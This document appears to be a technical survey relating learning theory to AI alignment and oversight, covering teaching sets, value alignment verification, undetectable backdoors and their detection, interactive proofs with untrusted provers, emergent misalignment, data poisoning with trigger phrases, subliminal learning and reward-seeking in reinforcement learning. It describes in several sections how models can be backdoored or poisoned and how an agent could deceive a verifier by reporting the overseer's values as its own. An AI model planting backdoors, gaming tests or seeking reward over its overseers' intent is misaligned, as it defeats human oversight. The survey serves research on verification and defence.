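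To get further, the learner would have to know how the overseer errs on these inputs. When there are two possible actions, knowing which inputs are affected is not enough. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) argues otherwise, claiming that a reliable flag for the hard cases where human feedback is biased is enough to tell apart two worlds that differ only on those cases. Suppose that in one world action X is better on the hard cases, and people choose it 60% of the time. In the other, action Y is better, and people choose it 40% of the time. People choose X 60% of the time in both worlds, so a learner that knows which cases are flagged still can't tell whether to reverse the answers.

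## Checking a finished system by questioning it

An overseer who had no part in training a system may still have to decide whether it follows the target. They can do this by testing it on a teaching set for the target. Suppose the target is "1 and 2", and the overseer knows that the system follows one of the 16 rules in the running example. They give it 1100, 0111 and 1011. If it blocks 1100 and allows the other two, it follows the target, because each of the other 15 rules gives a different answer on at least one of the three.

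An exam that catches every rival must include, for each rival, an input where its answer differs from the target's, so the shortest exam has as many questions as the smallest teaching set. The examiner can't shorten it by choosing each question based on earlier answers, because a system that follows the target always gives the expected answers. It therefore always gets the same questions, and those have to rule out every rival.

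If the rule may have a single exception, the exam has to cover every input, just as a teaching set would. The system must also behave in use as it did in the exam, which is doubtful for a model that can tell when it is being tested.

### A driving test for values

*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to agents that take many actions in a row. The goal is a "driver's test", a short list of questions that an examiner can write once and put to any agent.

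The human has a reward function R, which gives every state a number. Let V*(s) be the most total reward anyone can collect from state s onwards, with later rewards counting for less, and let V(s) be what the agent's policy collects, both measured by the human's R. The agent is ε-aligned if

V*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε for every state s,

and exactly aligned if this holds with ε = 0.

Two assumptions take the place of the concept class. First, the agent is rational, meaning it always picks an action that is best under its own reward function. Second, the agent's reward function and the human's are both weighted sums of the same k features of a state, such as "this square is water", so they can differ only in their weights.

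The examiner shouldn't simply check whether the weights are equal, because doubling all of them changes nothing about what the agent does. The test is whether the agent's weights make each of the human's best actions strictly better than every other action. For a state s, a best action a and a worse action b, let Φ(s, a) and Φ(s, b) be the discounted feature totals that follow from each if the agent then acts as the human would want. The agent's weights w′ have to satisfy

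w′ · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

for every such s, a and b. Many of these inequalities follow from others, and the examiner can drop them. The inequality has to be strict because an agent whose weights are all zero is indifferent between all actions. Anything it does counts as rational, including what the human wants and the opposite.

Brown and colleagues proved that four kinds of question allow exact verification under these assumptions.

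| What the examiner asks for | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| The agent's weights | 1 |
| The reward the agent assigns to a state | at most k |
| The total reward the agent expects from a state or action | at most k(b + 1), if an action can lead to at most b different states |
| Which of two courses of action the agent prefers | few, because random questions shrink the set of possible weights exponentially fast |

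In one example, an agent crosses an island to reach a goal worth 50 points. It loses 1 point for each ordinary square it crosses and 50 for each square of water. Two preference questions are enough to verify any rational agent in this setting. One checks that the agent would rather finish than wander over more ordinary squares, and the other checks that it prefers crossing ordinary squares to crossing water.

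The agent has to answer truthfully, however. One that wanted to pass could work out the human's weights and report those as its own.

### Watching what the agent does

An examiner who can only observe actions doesn't have to trust what the agent says, but no finite number of observations can verify exact alignment, because the agent's policy may be partly random. If the agent takes a disastrous action in some state with probability 1%, it has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests of that state. More tests lower that chance, but never to zero. Even if the policy isn't random, an examiner who assumes nothing about it has to test every state.

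Brown and colleagues therefore tried several ways of choosing a few revealing states. In small random grid worlds, the most accurate method took its states from an algorithm for teaching by demonstration and was nearly perfect. They also tested the harder case in which the human can't write down a reward function and can only compare examples. In a driving simulation with artificial preferences, some tests classified every agent correctly, one of them with only six questions. In a pilot with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%.

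If the examiner can build environments for the test, two are enough to verify ε-alignment in every environment that has the same states and rewards. The examiner scales the human's rewards so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. In every other state, the agent can stay there forever or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability α and to the worst one otherwise. An agent that values a state at 0.6 should accept the gamble when α is above 0.6 and refuse it when α is below that.

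The first environment sets α slightly below the human's value for each state, and the second sets it slightly above. An agent that always stays in the first and always gambles in the second must value every state almost exactly as the human does. The margin on either side is ε(1 − γ)/2, where γ is the factor by which rewards shrink with each step. If ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, the margin is 0.01, so for a state worth 0.6 the two gambles succeed 59% and 61% of the time.

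The examiner needs two environments and has to see the agent's choice in every state of both. With 1,000 states, that is nearly 2,000 choices. The proof also divides by the difference between the agent's best and worst rewards, so it doesn't cover an agent that is indifferent between all states. Such an agent could make all the right choices by chance during the test and then do anything in use.

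### Suppliers with something to hide

Brown and colleagues assume that an agent's behaviour always follows from its values, even if those values are wrong. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) drop this assumption and consider a supplier who wants to deceive the examiner. For example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The classifier does well on the bank's test cases but contains a backdoor. Anyone with a secret key can make tiny changes to an application, for instance in the last digits of the amount, that cause the classifier to approve it.

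Random tests miss the backdoor because the altered applications that trigger it almost never come up by chance. Carefully chosen questions don't help either, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a supplier can put a backdoor into any classifier so that no efficient examiner can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. The proof relies on the difficulty of forging digital signatures, as does Angluin and Kharitonov's argument about membership queries.

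A backdoor is worse than the rivals that made teaching sets so large, which differ from the target on a single input. Every ordinary application has a slightly altered version that the backdoored classifier gets wrong, yet an examiner without the key can't find one.

Looking inside the system may not help. Goldwasser and colleagues proved, again under cryptographic assumptions, that for two simple kinds of network an efficient examiner can't detect the backdoor even with the complete network and its training data. The supplier runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. The proof doesn't cover the large networks in use today, but it shows that inspection can't in general rule out a backdoor.

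The bank can try to disable a backdoor without finding it. It can supply the random numbers itself and demand a proof that the company ran the training correctly, though this doesn't work if the company also chooses the training method. It can also add random noise to each application before classifying it. That helps only if the bank knows roughly how large the secret changes are, and a company that expects the noise can design the backdoor to withstand it.

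### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

The bank doesn't need to find the backdoor in advance if it can recognise a suspicious application when one comes in. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task as a game:

1. An attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an original rule f from some class.
2. Chance picks one input from the distribution as the trigger.
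3. The attacker picks an altered rule f* from the same class. It must give the trigger the opposite label, but it may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f and a random input or f* and the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender sees the full description of the rule it receives and can run it on other inputs. Guessing wins half the time.

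It matters that the attacker chooses f before seeing the trigger. Suppose they could choose it afterwards, in the class of 16 rules that each block exactly one input. They would let f block only the trigger and f* block only some other random input. Whichever pair the defender receives, it then sees a rule that blocks one random input, together with an unrelated random input, apart from coincidences, so it can only guess which pair it has. The attacker has removed an exception instead of adding one, and neither rule looks more natural than the other.

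Under the actual order, the attacker has to commit to f first. Suppose f blocks only 0000 and the trigger turns out to be 0110. Then f* has to be "block only 0110", since no other rule in the class blocks 0110. The defender receives this rule together with the input it blocks, a match that would happen by chance in only one game in 16. If the defender raises the alarm whenever the rule blocks the input, it loses one game in 16. With 20 conditions, it loses about one in a million.

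### How rare the change must be

For a class of VC dimension d, Christiano and colleagues proved that some defender wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and that no defender can guarantee more than 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, or one half if that is larger. In the running example d is 4, so for ε = 0.1% these bounds are 94% and 99.85%. Defenders can reliably catch changes with an error rate far below about 1/d, but once ε reaches 1/(d − 1) an attacker can reduce them to guessing. If the class has a VC dimension of a million, a change that affects one input in a million can go unnoticed.

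The upper limit comes from an attacker who makes both rules look ordinary. Suppose the inputs 1011, 1101 and 1110 have a probability of 10% each and 0111 has the remaining 70%. The attacker picks f at random from the eight rules that require condition 1. If the trigger is 1101, the attacker adds condition 3 to the rule, or removes it if it is already there. For example, "1 and 2" becomes "1, 2 and 3". This changes the label of 1101 but not those of the other three inputs. Either rule could have been the original, so the defender has to guess whenever one of the three 10% inputs comes up, and wins at most 85% of the time.

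For the lower limit, the defender tries to work out what the original rule would have said about the input in front of it:

- It draws a small random sample of inputs and labels them with the rule it received.
- From these labels alone, it predicts the label of the input in question. A known method does this with an error rate of at most d/m from m − 1 labelled inputs.
- It repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the label that the rule actually gives, it raises the alarm.

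A larger sample makes each prediction more accurate but is more likely to include an input on which the attacker changed the rule. The proof uses samples of about m = 1/(5ε) inputs, so that at most a fifth of the samples include such an input, and the vote corrects for those. With d = 4 and ε = 0.1%, each sample has 200 inputs, each prediction from unaltered labels is wrong at most 2% of the time, and the defender loses at most about 6% of games.

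This defence needs no labels from an overseer, since the suspect rule labels the samples itself. It works because a rule that differs from an ordinary one on very few inputs has to be an unusual member of the class, and relearning it from a small sample tends to remove what is unusual. But the defence only detects departures from the original rule f, so if f was wrong about an input, the vote will repeat the mistake.

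### Defences that take too long

The prediction method takes exponential time in general. If the class has an efficient PAC learner, the defender can use that instead, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable.

Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, given standard cryptographic assumptions and a way to obfuscate programs. Obfuscation rewrites programs so that no efficient examiner can tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs with the same behaviour. The attacker in the proof changes the output on a single input and uses obfuscation to hide the change. A defender with unlimited time would win nearly every game, because the VC dimension of these circuits grows only polynomially with the number of conditions, while the change affects one input in 2ⁿ.

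Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree checks a series of conditions, following a branch for each answer until it reaches a leaf, which gives the label. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to look at how many conditions the tree checked. For trees with at most 100 leaves and a 5% tolerance for losing, the defender raises the alarm if the input lands in a leaf at least 11 conditions deep. Fewer than one input in 2,000 reaches any given leaf that deep, so with at most 100 leaves, a random input sets off the alarm at most 5% of the time.

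The trigger nearly always follows a long path in the altered tree, provided the change affects fewer than one input in four million. The two trees disagree on the trigger, so they also disagree on every input that matches it in all the conditions that either tree checks for the trigger. For such inputs to be this rare, the two paths together must check many conditions. The path in the original tree is probably short, so the one in the altered tree has to be long.

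Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for an AI system that cooperates only when it detects signs of training. They note that the analogy does not hold for the trigger, which is random in their game. In the AI system, training itself would have produced the bad behaviour, so a defender who trains a new model on samples might produce it again. They have more hope for defences like the one for decision trees, which examine how the system arrived at its answer, but they know of few examples. An overseer would at least have the training data and a record of the training process, which the defender in the game lacks.

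### One helper who may be lying

Someone with more data or computing power could do most of the checking for the overseer, even if the overseer doesn't trust them. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) call this helper a prover and the overseer a verifier. The prover proposes a rule and tries to convince the verifier that it is nearly as good as the best rule in the class. An honest prover should nearly always succeed, while a dishonest one should nearly always fail to get a bad rule accepted, however much computing power it has.

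If some rule in the class makes no errors, the verifier needs little from the prover beyond a proposed rule, which the verifier can check by random testing.

Verification is harder when every rule in the class makes mistakes. A proposed rule with 15% error may be the best available or a very poor choice, and testing it more thoroughly won't show which. The verifier needs evidence that the other rules are no better.

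For cutoffs on a line, the prover can supply this evidence by reporting two percentages. Suppose a rule calls every number above its cutoff dangerous. Suppose also that 10% of all cases are dangerous and below 0.4, while another 10% are safe and above 0.6. A cutoff low enough to get any of the first group right gets the whole second group wrong. Every cutoff therefore has an error of at least 10%, and the verifier can check the two percentages with a modest random sample.

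Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues extended this to rules made of d separate cutoffs. The prover states how the errors are spread over the d segments, and the verifier tests whether its own samples fit that distribution. Testing a stated distribution takes far fewer samples than estimating an unknown one, so the verifier needs on the order of √d samples, while learning takes on the order of d. With d = 10,000, that is roughly 100 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) shows that, in general, verifying a learned rule is closely related to testing whether samples come from a stated distribution.

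The savings have limits. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues also built a class for which verifying takes about as many samples as learning. Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, reports that for every class of VC dimension d, the verifier needs at least on the order of √d/ε² random samples.

When a verifier has plenty of inputs but few labels, it can ask the prover to label inputs and mix in some whose labels it already knows. This can catch a prover who mislabels many inputs. Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024), in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, proved that the verifier needs only a constant number of labelled examples for any class if the honest prover may take unlimited time. With an efficient prover, they found large reductions in the number of examples needed for particular classes. For example, if a rule depends on only k of n conditions and all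 inputs are equally likely, the verifier needs on the order of 2ᵏ random examples, however large n is.

### Two helpers who watch each other

Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, give the verifier two provers, at least one of them honest, without saying which. The task is to choose the better of two models. To judge errors to within one percentage point, the overseer has to provide roughly this many labels, ignoring constants:

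| Help available | Labels from the overseer |
|---|---|
| None | 10,000 |
| One untrusted prover | 100, hidden from the prover |
| Two competing provers | 1 |

Two provers also make a much stronger guarantee possible. With high probability, the verifier picks a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one, still with a single label from the overseer. If the better model fails on one input in a billion and ε is 10%, the chosen model fails on at most 1.1 in a billion. If one model is perfect and the other has a single exception, the verifier finds the perfect one. With only one prover, the verifier would need the true labels of almost all inputs for this. (When some mistakes are worse than others, the factor is 3 + ε.)

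Only the inputs where the two models disagree matter, since on all others both are right or both are wrong. The verifier therefore needs a random sample of the disagreements, which may be far too rare to find by chance. The provers can find them, but the verifier has to check what they report.

The check starts by counting the inputs on which two models disagree. With four conditions, the models "1 and 2" and "1, 2 and 3" disagree on two inputs, 1100 and 1101. Suppose a dishonest prover claims three disagreements. The verifier makes it split its claim in two and asks the other prover which half is false.

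| Inputs in question | How the dishonest prover splits its claim of disagreements | Half that the honest prover disputes |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 0 if condition 1 fails, 3 if it holds | condition 1 holds |
| Condition 1 holds | 0 if condition 2 fails, 3 if it holds | condition 2 holds |
| Conditions 1 and 2 hold | 2 if condition 3 fails, 1 if it holds | condition 3 holds |
| Conditions 1, 2 and 3 hold | 0 for 1110, 1 for 1111 | 1111 |

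The verifier runs both models on 1111, sees that both block it, and rejects the claim. If a total is false, the count for at least one of its halves must also be false, so the dishonest prover can't avoid being caught. With n conditions, the procedure takes n rounds, even though there are 2ⁿ inputs.

The verifier can then draw a disagreement at random. It might ask for the second one in numerical order, and the provers should answer 1101. The verifier then uses the same counting procedure to check that exactly one disagreement comes before 1101.

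Finally, the verifier has the provers label the sampled inputs and picks the model with fewer errors. The sample size grows with 1/ε² but doesn't depend on how rare the disagreements are. The verifier accepts the provers' labels until they differ. It then asks the overseer for the true label, which shows which prover lied, and uses only the other prover's labels from then on.

### What the provers have to do

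The provers take on the work that the overseer no longer does. In general, they have to run both models on every possible input to find where the models disagree. With 20 conditions, this is easy for a computer. With 40, it takes about a trillion runs of each model, and with several hundred it is impossible. Canetti and colleagues proved that this can't be avoided in general. If each model blocks one unknown input, a prover that can only run the models has to try nearly every input. Even a full description of both models doesn't remove the difficulty, because a fast protocol could then solve 3-SAT, a standard problem that computer scientists believe takes exponential time. The provers can be fast in special cases, such as when both models depend on only a few conditions and everyone knows which ones.

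The verifier must also be able to ask for the true label of any input it chooses, and it must know how likely each input is. If it lacks either, it needs at least on the order of 1/η labelled samples to get within η of the better model's error rate.

The proof requires one prover to follow the protocol. Canetti and colleagues suggest, but don't prove for learning, that two selfish provers with opposite goals would often do as well, since each gains by exposing the other. A related protocol for checking computations, already in commercial use, relies on the same incentive. Shared mistakes are as much of a problem with provers as with reviewers. If both provers give 1100 the wrong label, the verifier sees no disagreement and never asks the overseer.

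The outcome can also depend entirely on the one label that the overseer provides. If that label is wrong, the verifier concludes that the honest prover lied and believes the dishonest one about every label that follows.

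## Where language models differ from the learner in the theory

Most of these theorems assume a consistent learner, which starts with a known set of rules and may hold any rule that fits the labels. Language models differ from this learner because they can represent an enormous set of rules, they make mistakes when they compare a rule with a case, and their training strongly favours some of the rules that fit the labels over others.

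### How many rules a network can represent

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis showed that one extra attention head lets an idealised transformer make an exception on any single input. If a real model has that much spare capacity, exact identification requires a label for every one of those prompts.

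PAC learning needs far fewer cases, but still too many. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2^16,000,000,000 possible settings, so it can represent at most that many rules. The counting argument that gave 568 random cases for the running example's 16 rules gives about 1.1 trillion for this class, with the same 1% error and 95% confidence. A learner that always proposes the majority vote might need 16 billion counterexamples.

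Many settings produce the same rule, so the true numbers are lower, though nobody knows by how much. A large class also has the advantage of being more likely to contain the target. An overseer who only tests a finished model needs just 299 random cases without a mistake to rule out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence, whatever the model's size.

### Can anyone predict the number of mistakes?

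The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force. Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety* that nobody can work it out for a language model's safe responses, and that this makes the model harder to attack.

Spelda and Stritecky treat each token as an input and each possible response as a rule, which labels a token 1 if the response contains it. The safe responses to forbidden requests form the concept class. As the model writes, it predicts whether each candidate token belongs to the safe response, and every wrong prediction is a mistake. Manurangsi and Rubinstein (2017) proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Littlestone dimension to within an arbitrary constant factor, even with a full table of the rules and their labels. Spelda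 and Stritecky conclude that neither a responsible user nor an attacker can predict how many mistakes the model will make, which they call "safety symmetry".

The hardness theorem has limited relevance to language models. It concerns the hardest classes, which Manurangsi and Rubinstein constructed to prove it, and nobody has shown that safe responses form such a class. The logarithmic upper bound on mistakes is also easy to compute. With a million safe responses, the best learner makes at most 20 mistakes.

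An attacker needs only one prompt that works and can find it by trial and error, without knowing the dimension. Spelda and Stritecky mention automated searches for text that makes a model comply with a forbidden request, and the same text often works on other models. Their theorem also gives the attacker the table of which tokens each safe response contains.

Their evidence comes from a handful of prompts. In one, they gave GPT-4o the paper by Manurangsi and Rubinstein and asked what we can learn from the difficulty of computing the Littlestone dimension. They had picked a sentence from the paper as the safe answer, and the model's reply began with it. They set the mistake bound at 13 because the sentence has 13 tokens, but that is the length of a response, not a Littlestone dimension. A class that contains only one response has dimension 0, and a class needs at least 2¹³ = 8,192 rules to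 have dimension 13.

The remaining argument is that an overseer can't, in general, efficiently compute a worst-case mistake bound from a description of the class. This is more of a problem for the overseer than for the attacker. Spelda and Stritecky make a similar point about planted behaviour: if someone has corrupted the model's training, it is the auditors who have to search for responses they don't know.

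### Learners that misjudge a case

The theory also assumes that a learner can tell whether a rule fits a case. Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026), in *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors*, study learners that sometimes get this wrong. The probability of a mistake depends on both the rule and the case. Checking whether 8,250,715,087,503 is prime is harder than checking whether it is even, and harder than checking whether 27 is prime.

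Elimination works poorly with such mistakes. Suppose the learner in the running example sees 1100, 0111 and 1011, all correctly labelled, and each check has a 10% chance of going wrong. The target then has only a 73% chance of surviving all three checks. Extra cases lower this chance. With 20 conditions, 52 cases were enough to protect the target against eight wrong labels, but at this error rate the target would have about a 0.4% chance of surviving 52 checks.

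A more careful learner picks the rule that seems to fit the most cases, as it would to tolerate wrong labels. Extra cases can still hurt this learner, although Telle and colleagues state as a theorem that they can't if the chance of a mistake is below one half and depends only on the case. Suppose the target is "1 and 2", the only other rule left is "1", and the learner never misjudges 1011, which "1" blocks and the target allows. This case alone is enough to identify the target. Now the overseer adds 1100, which can't help separate the rules because both block it, and the learner has a 10% chance of misjudging it for each rule. There is a 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% chance that the learner counts 1100 against the target but not against "1", which leaves the two rules tied.

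Telle and colleagues tested whether easy cases teach better, using OpenAI's GPT-5-nano with its reasoning effort set to minimal. They chose a small model because stronger ones make almost no mistakes on this task. The five possible rules were "multiple of 5", 7, 11, 13 or 17, and the cases were numbers up to 1,000. They first measured how hard each number was to check by asking the model 20 times for each rule whether the number fit it, for example whether 13 divides it. Then they took the numbers that fit exactly one rule and asked the model 100 times which rule that was.

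Numbers that were easy to check always gave a teaching error below 10%, and often zero. An overseer who ignored how hard numbers were to check could easily pick one with an error above 50%, and for some numbers the model was wrong every time. Some numbers that were hard to check still gave a low teaching error, especially multiples of 5. A model can identify 305 as a multiple of 5 without being able to determine whether it is a multiple of 13.

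The results were much worse when the model had to combine two numbers. To teach "multiple of 5", the overseer might give 35 as a multiple and 119 as a non-multiple. The first number leaves 5 and 7 as possible answers, and the second rules out 7. Telle and colleagues chose this pair with a method that accounts for checking errors, but the model still answered wrongly 77% of the time. A random guess among the five rules would be wrong 80% of the time. Across the five targets, pairs chosen this way failed between 39% and 100% of the time.

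These results come from single prompts that listed the five rules, so they don't show how well a model learns from training. But they show that a set of cases can identify a rule in principle and still fail to teach it to a particular learner. An overseer who can measure which cases are easy for a model should use those, even if a smaller set of harder cases would also identify the rule.

### Knowing a rule and applying it

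A learner that has picked the right rule may still misapply it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently 18 recent models answer questions that most people find easy. The test has 136 families of questions, each with an original and three variants that need the same skill but differ in small ways, such as names or layout.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. But when a model had to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, the five averaged 85.8%. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions that it got right on only some tries. Asking again would reveal only the second kind of failure.

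The failures look like isolated exceptions. When one of the 12 best models failed any question in a family, it usually failed only one and answered the other three correctly on all six tries. Failing one question hardly predicted failing the others in its family. Gemini 4 Carbon got every question right in 80.5% of families, and the expected figure would be 77.4% if its failures on the four questions were unrelated. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. That question drew 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three together drew only 11.

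Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one model had got wrong, so these numbers don't measure how common such exceptions are in ordinary use. About three quarters of the wrong answers were errors in reading an image, which has little to do with learning a rule. But some mistakes are closer to those in the theory. Models, nearly all of them small, made 132 slips in simple text procedures, and in 42 of these the model worked out the correct result and then gave a different final answer.

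This gives an examiner less reason to generalise from one case to similar ones. One correct answer doesn't show that the model will answer the same question correctly next time, or get a slightly different version right.

### Which of the remaining rules training picks

An ordinary teaching set works whichever rules the learner prefers, because only one rule fits its examples. A language model's training data always fit many rules, so what the model learns depends on which of them training favours.

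In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Every training example fit both the rule "write insecure code when asked for code" and the rule "harm the user whatever they ask", so none could rule out either one. When the users in the training data said they needed insecure code for a class on security, the effect on unrelated questions disappeared.

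This spread is partly predictable. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations. Before fine-tuning, they recorded each model's internal activity on 822 ordinary prompts and measured how far each prompt lay from the centre of the training data. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the answers became after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. The models showed almost no such pattern beforehand. (These figures come from grouping up to 20 prompts at a time, so single prompts may be harder to predict.)

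Distance here depends on how the model represents text, which may not match how a person would group it by topic. When Li and colleagues changed the format of the training data from advice to code, or from code to advice, but kept the content the same, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. An overseer who knew only the content of the examples would not have predicted this drop. But an overseer can measure the distances before training and then test the prompts most at risk.

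In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to see whether a different training run would find the narrow rule. They found no strong examples of runs that fitted the narrow data equally well but behaved better on other questions. The network may be able to represent a narrow rule, but training doesn't seem to reach it easily.

Researchers disagree about why training on bad medical advice or insecure code can make a model misaligned. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), some think that fine-tuning strengthens a harmful persona the model already contains, while others point to the intent implied by the examples or to the training process itself. Li and colleagues' results are evidence against a single persona or a single internal switch. When they took the internal direction associated with misalignment in a model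 trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, the medical model became more misaligned. Measurements of misalignment are also rough, since rates can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and the scores from Li and colleagues' automated judge had a correlation of only about 0.6 with human ratings.

### When the cases look harmless

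In teaching theory, a case matters only because of the rules it eliminates. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that training data can affect a language model in other ways. They instructed a model to love owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on those lists. An overseer who inspected every training example would have seen only numbers, but the copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect disappeared when the two models had different starting points, so the numbers did not contain a message about owls that every learner could read.

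A few bad examples can also change how a model behaves. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included some poisoned documents. About 250 of these documents were enough to make a model of any size tested produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

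This is surprising if we think of errors as a share of the data, as Kearns and Li's limit does. It makes more sense in terms of rivals. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it can't separate the normal rule from the rule with an exception for the trigger. Only the poisoned documents bear on that question, and they all support the exception. More clean data of the same kind therefore doesn't outvote them. (Gibberish is a fairly harmless behaviour, and a more complex one might need more examples.)

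### What reward brings along

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and the ones that earn a high reward become more likely. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how this changes traits that nobody meant to reward. Let s measure how strongly an answer shows a trait, and let ω be the factor by which one training step changes that answer's probability. If the score of a given answer stays fixed, the average level of the trait, T, changes by

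ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

the covariance of the two. Biologists know this as part of the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes a population. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and one step makes those answers 10% more likely and the others 10% less likely. The covariance is 0.05, so the share of flattering answers rises from 50% to 55%. It makes no difference whether the flattery earned the reward or merely tended to accompany good answers.

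In a small artificial model, Soubki and colleagues kept the reward the same and changed only how often the trait accompanied good answers. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. A trait that no answer shows at the start can't spread this way. They also trained a language model with half a billion parameters on arithmetic questions that included a user's suggested answer, and rewarded only correct answers. The equation closely tracked how far wrong suggestions swayed the model throughout training.

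Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a similar framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in every environment, such as reward-seeking, which means working out what will be rewarded and doing that. The forum post *Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion with a toy model. In the model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at first, because it gains from all of the training, while a habit that helps in only one of 100 environments gains from a hundredth of it.

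An overseer cannot eliminate the rule "do whatever the overseer will approve" by labeling cases, because the rule agrees with every label the overseer gives. The theory recommends varied cases because different cases eliminate different rivals to the intended rule, so a varied set should leave fewer of them. But varied cases may even make the learner more likely to adopt the approval rule, by eliminating narrower alternatives to it.

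### Why the bias usually helps

If training picked at random among all the rules that fit, language models would be useless. *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this with image classifiers. One network, with about 1.65 million parameters, learned the labels of 50,000 training images perfectly even when those labels were random. It could therefore represent rules that get the training images right and nearly everything else wrong. Yet when trained on the true labels, the same network classified more than 85% of new images correctly.

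The counting argument can't explain this. For a network of that size with 32 bits per parameter, it requires about 225 million images to guarantee an error below 15%. The network had 50,000, so its accuracy must have come mostly from the bias of training and the regularity of real images.

Theory can take such a bias into account. Suppose each rule has a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the learner picks the heaviest rule that fits. The number of cases it needs then depends on the target's weight w instead of the number of rules:

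m ≥ (ln(1/w) + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

If the target has a weight of one in a thousand, about 1,000 random cases are enough to reach an error of 1% with 95% confidence, even if the class contains every possible labelling. So a learner that prefers rules without exceptions can do well even in a class full of rules with exceptions.

Nobody can read these weights off a large network, so the formula explains why a network can generalise well but doesn't guarantee that it will for a given target. Like any PAC guarantee, the formula limits only the average error, so a poisoned model can satisfy the bound and still produce gibberish whenever the trigger appears.

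## Where training feedback differs from the teacher in the theory

Developers rarely give a language model the plain labels the theorems describe. They show it examples of good work, ask people which of two answers is better, and look for inputs that make it misbehave. Each kind of feedback resembles a teaching set or a query but lacks something the guarantees depend on.

| Feedback | Nearest counterpart in the theory | What the guarantee loses |
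|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Teaching set | Cases that show what to avoid |
| Choices between two answers | Membership queries with some wrong answers | A verdict on each answer by itself |
| Red-teaming and user reports | Equivalence queries | Reliable acceptance |

### Demonstrations, choices and complaints

A person demonstrating a job normally performs only permitted actions. In the running example, the target allows 12 of the 16 inputs. Demonstrating all 12 would still leave four possible rules: "1 and 2", "1, 2 and 3", "1, 2 and 4", and "1, 2, 3 and 4". The last blocks only 1111, so it allows three of the four inputs the overseer wants blocked. Demonstrating just 0111 and 1011 would leave the same four rules, so the other ten demonstrations rule out nothing more. Developers can address this by also writing refusals for the model to copy, but then they have to think of the dangerous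 requests themselves.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists further problems with learning from demonstrations. A learner generally can't recover a person's goals reliably from demonstrations, and a learner that copies a person struggles to do better than that person. People also often demonstrate something other than what they would want from a machine, which amounts to giving false labels.

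Choosing between two answers is easier than labelling one, and a choice can carry more information than a single label. Suppose the overseer may also reply "no difference". If they prefer 0111 to 1100, the target must allow 0111 and block 1100, which leaves only "1" and "1 and 2". If they also prefer 1011 to 1100, only "1 and 2" is left, so the two comparisons have given the same information as three labels.

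The target blocks both 1100 and 1110, but an overseer who has to pick one might pick 1100 because it looks simpler. A learner that treats this choice as reliable evidence concludes that the target allows 1100 and blocks 1110. Every rule that fits this conclusion requires condition 3, and the target does not, so the learner eliminates the target. Treating choices as noisy evidence prevents a single choice from doing this, but if most people share the same irrelevant preference, more comparisons strengthen the wrong conclusion.

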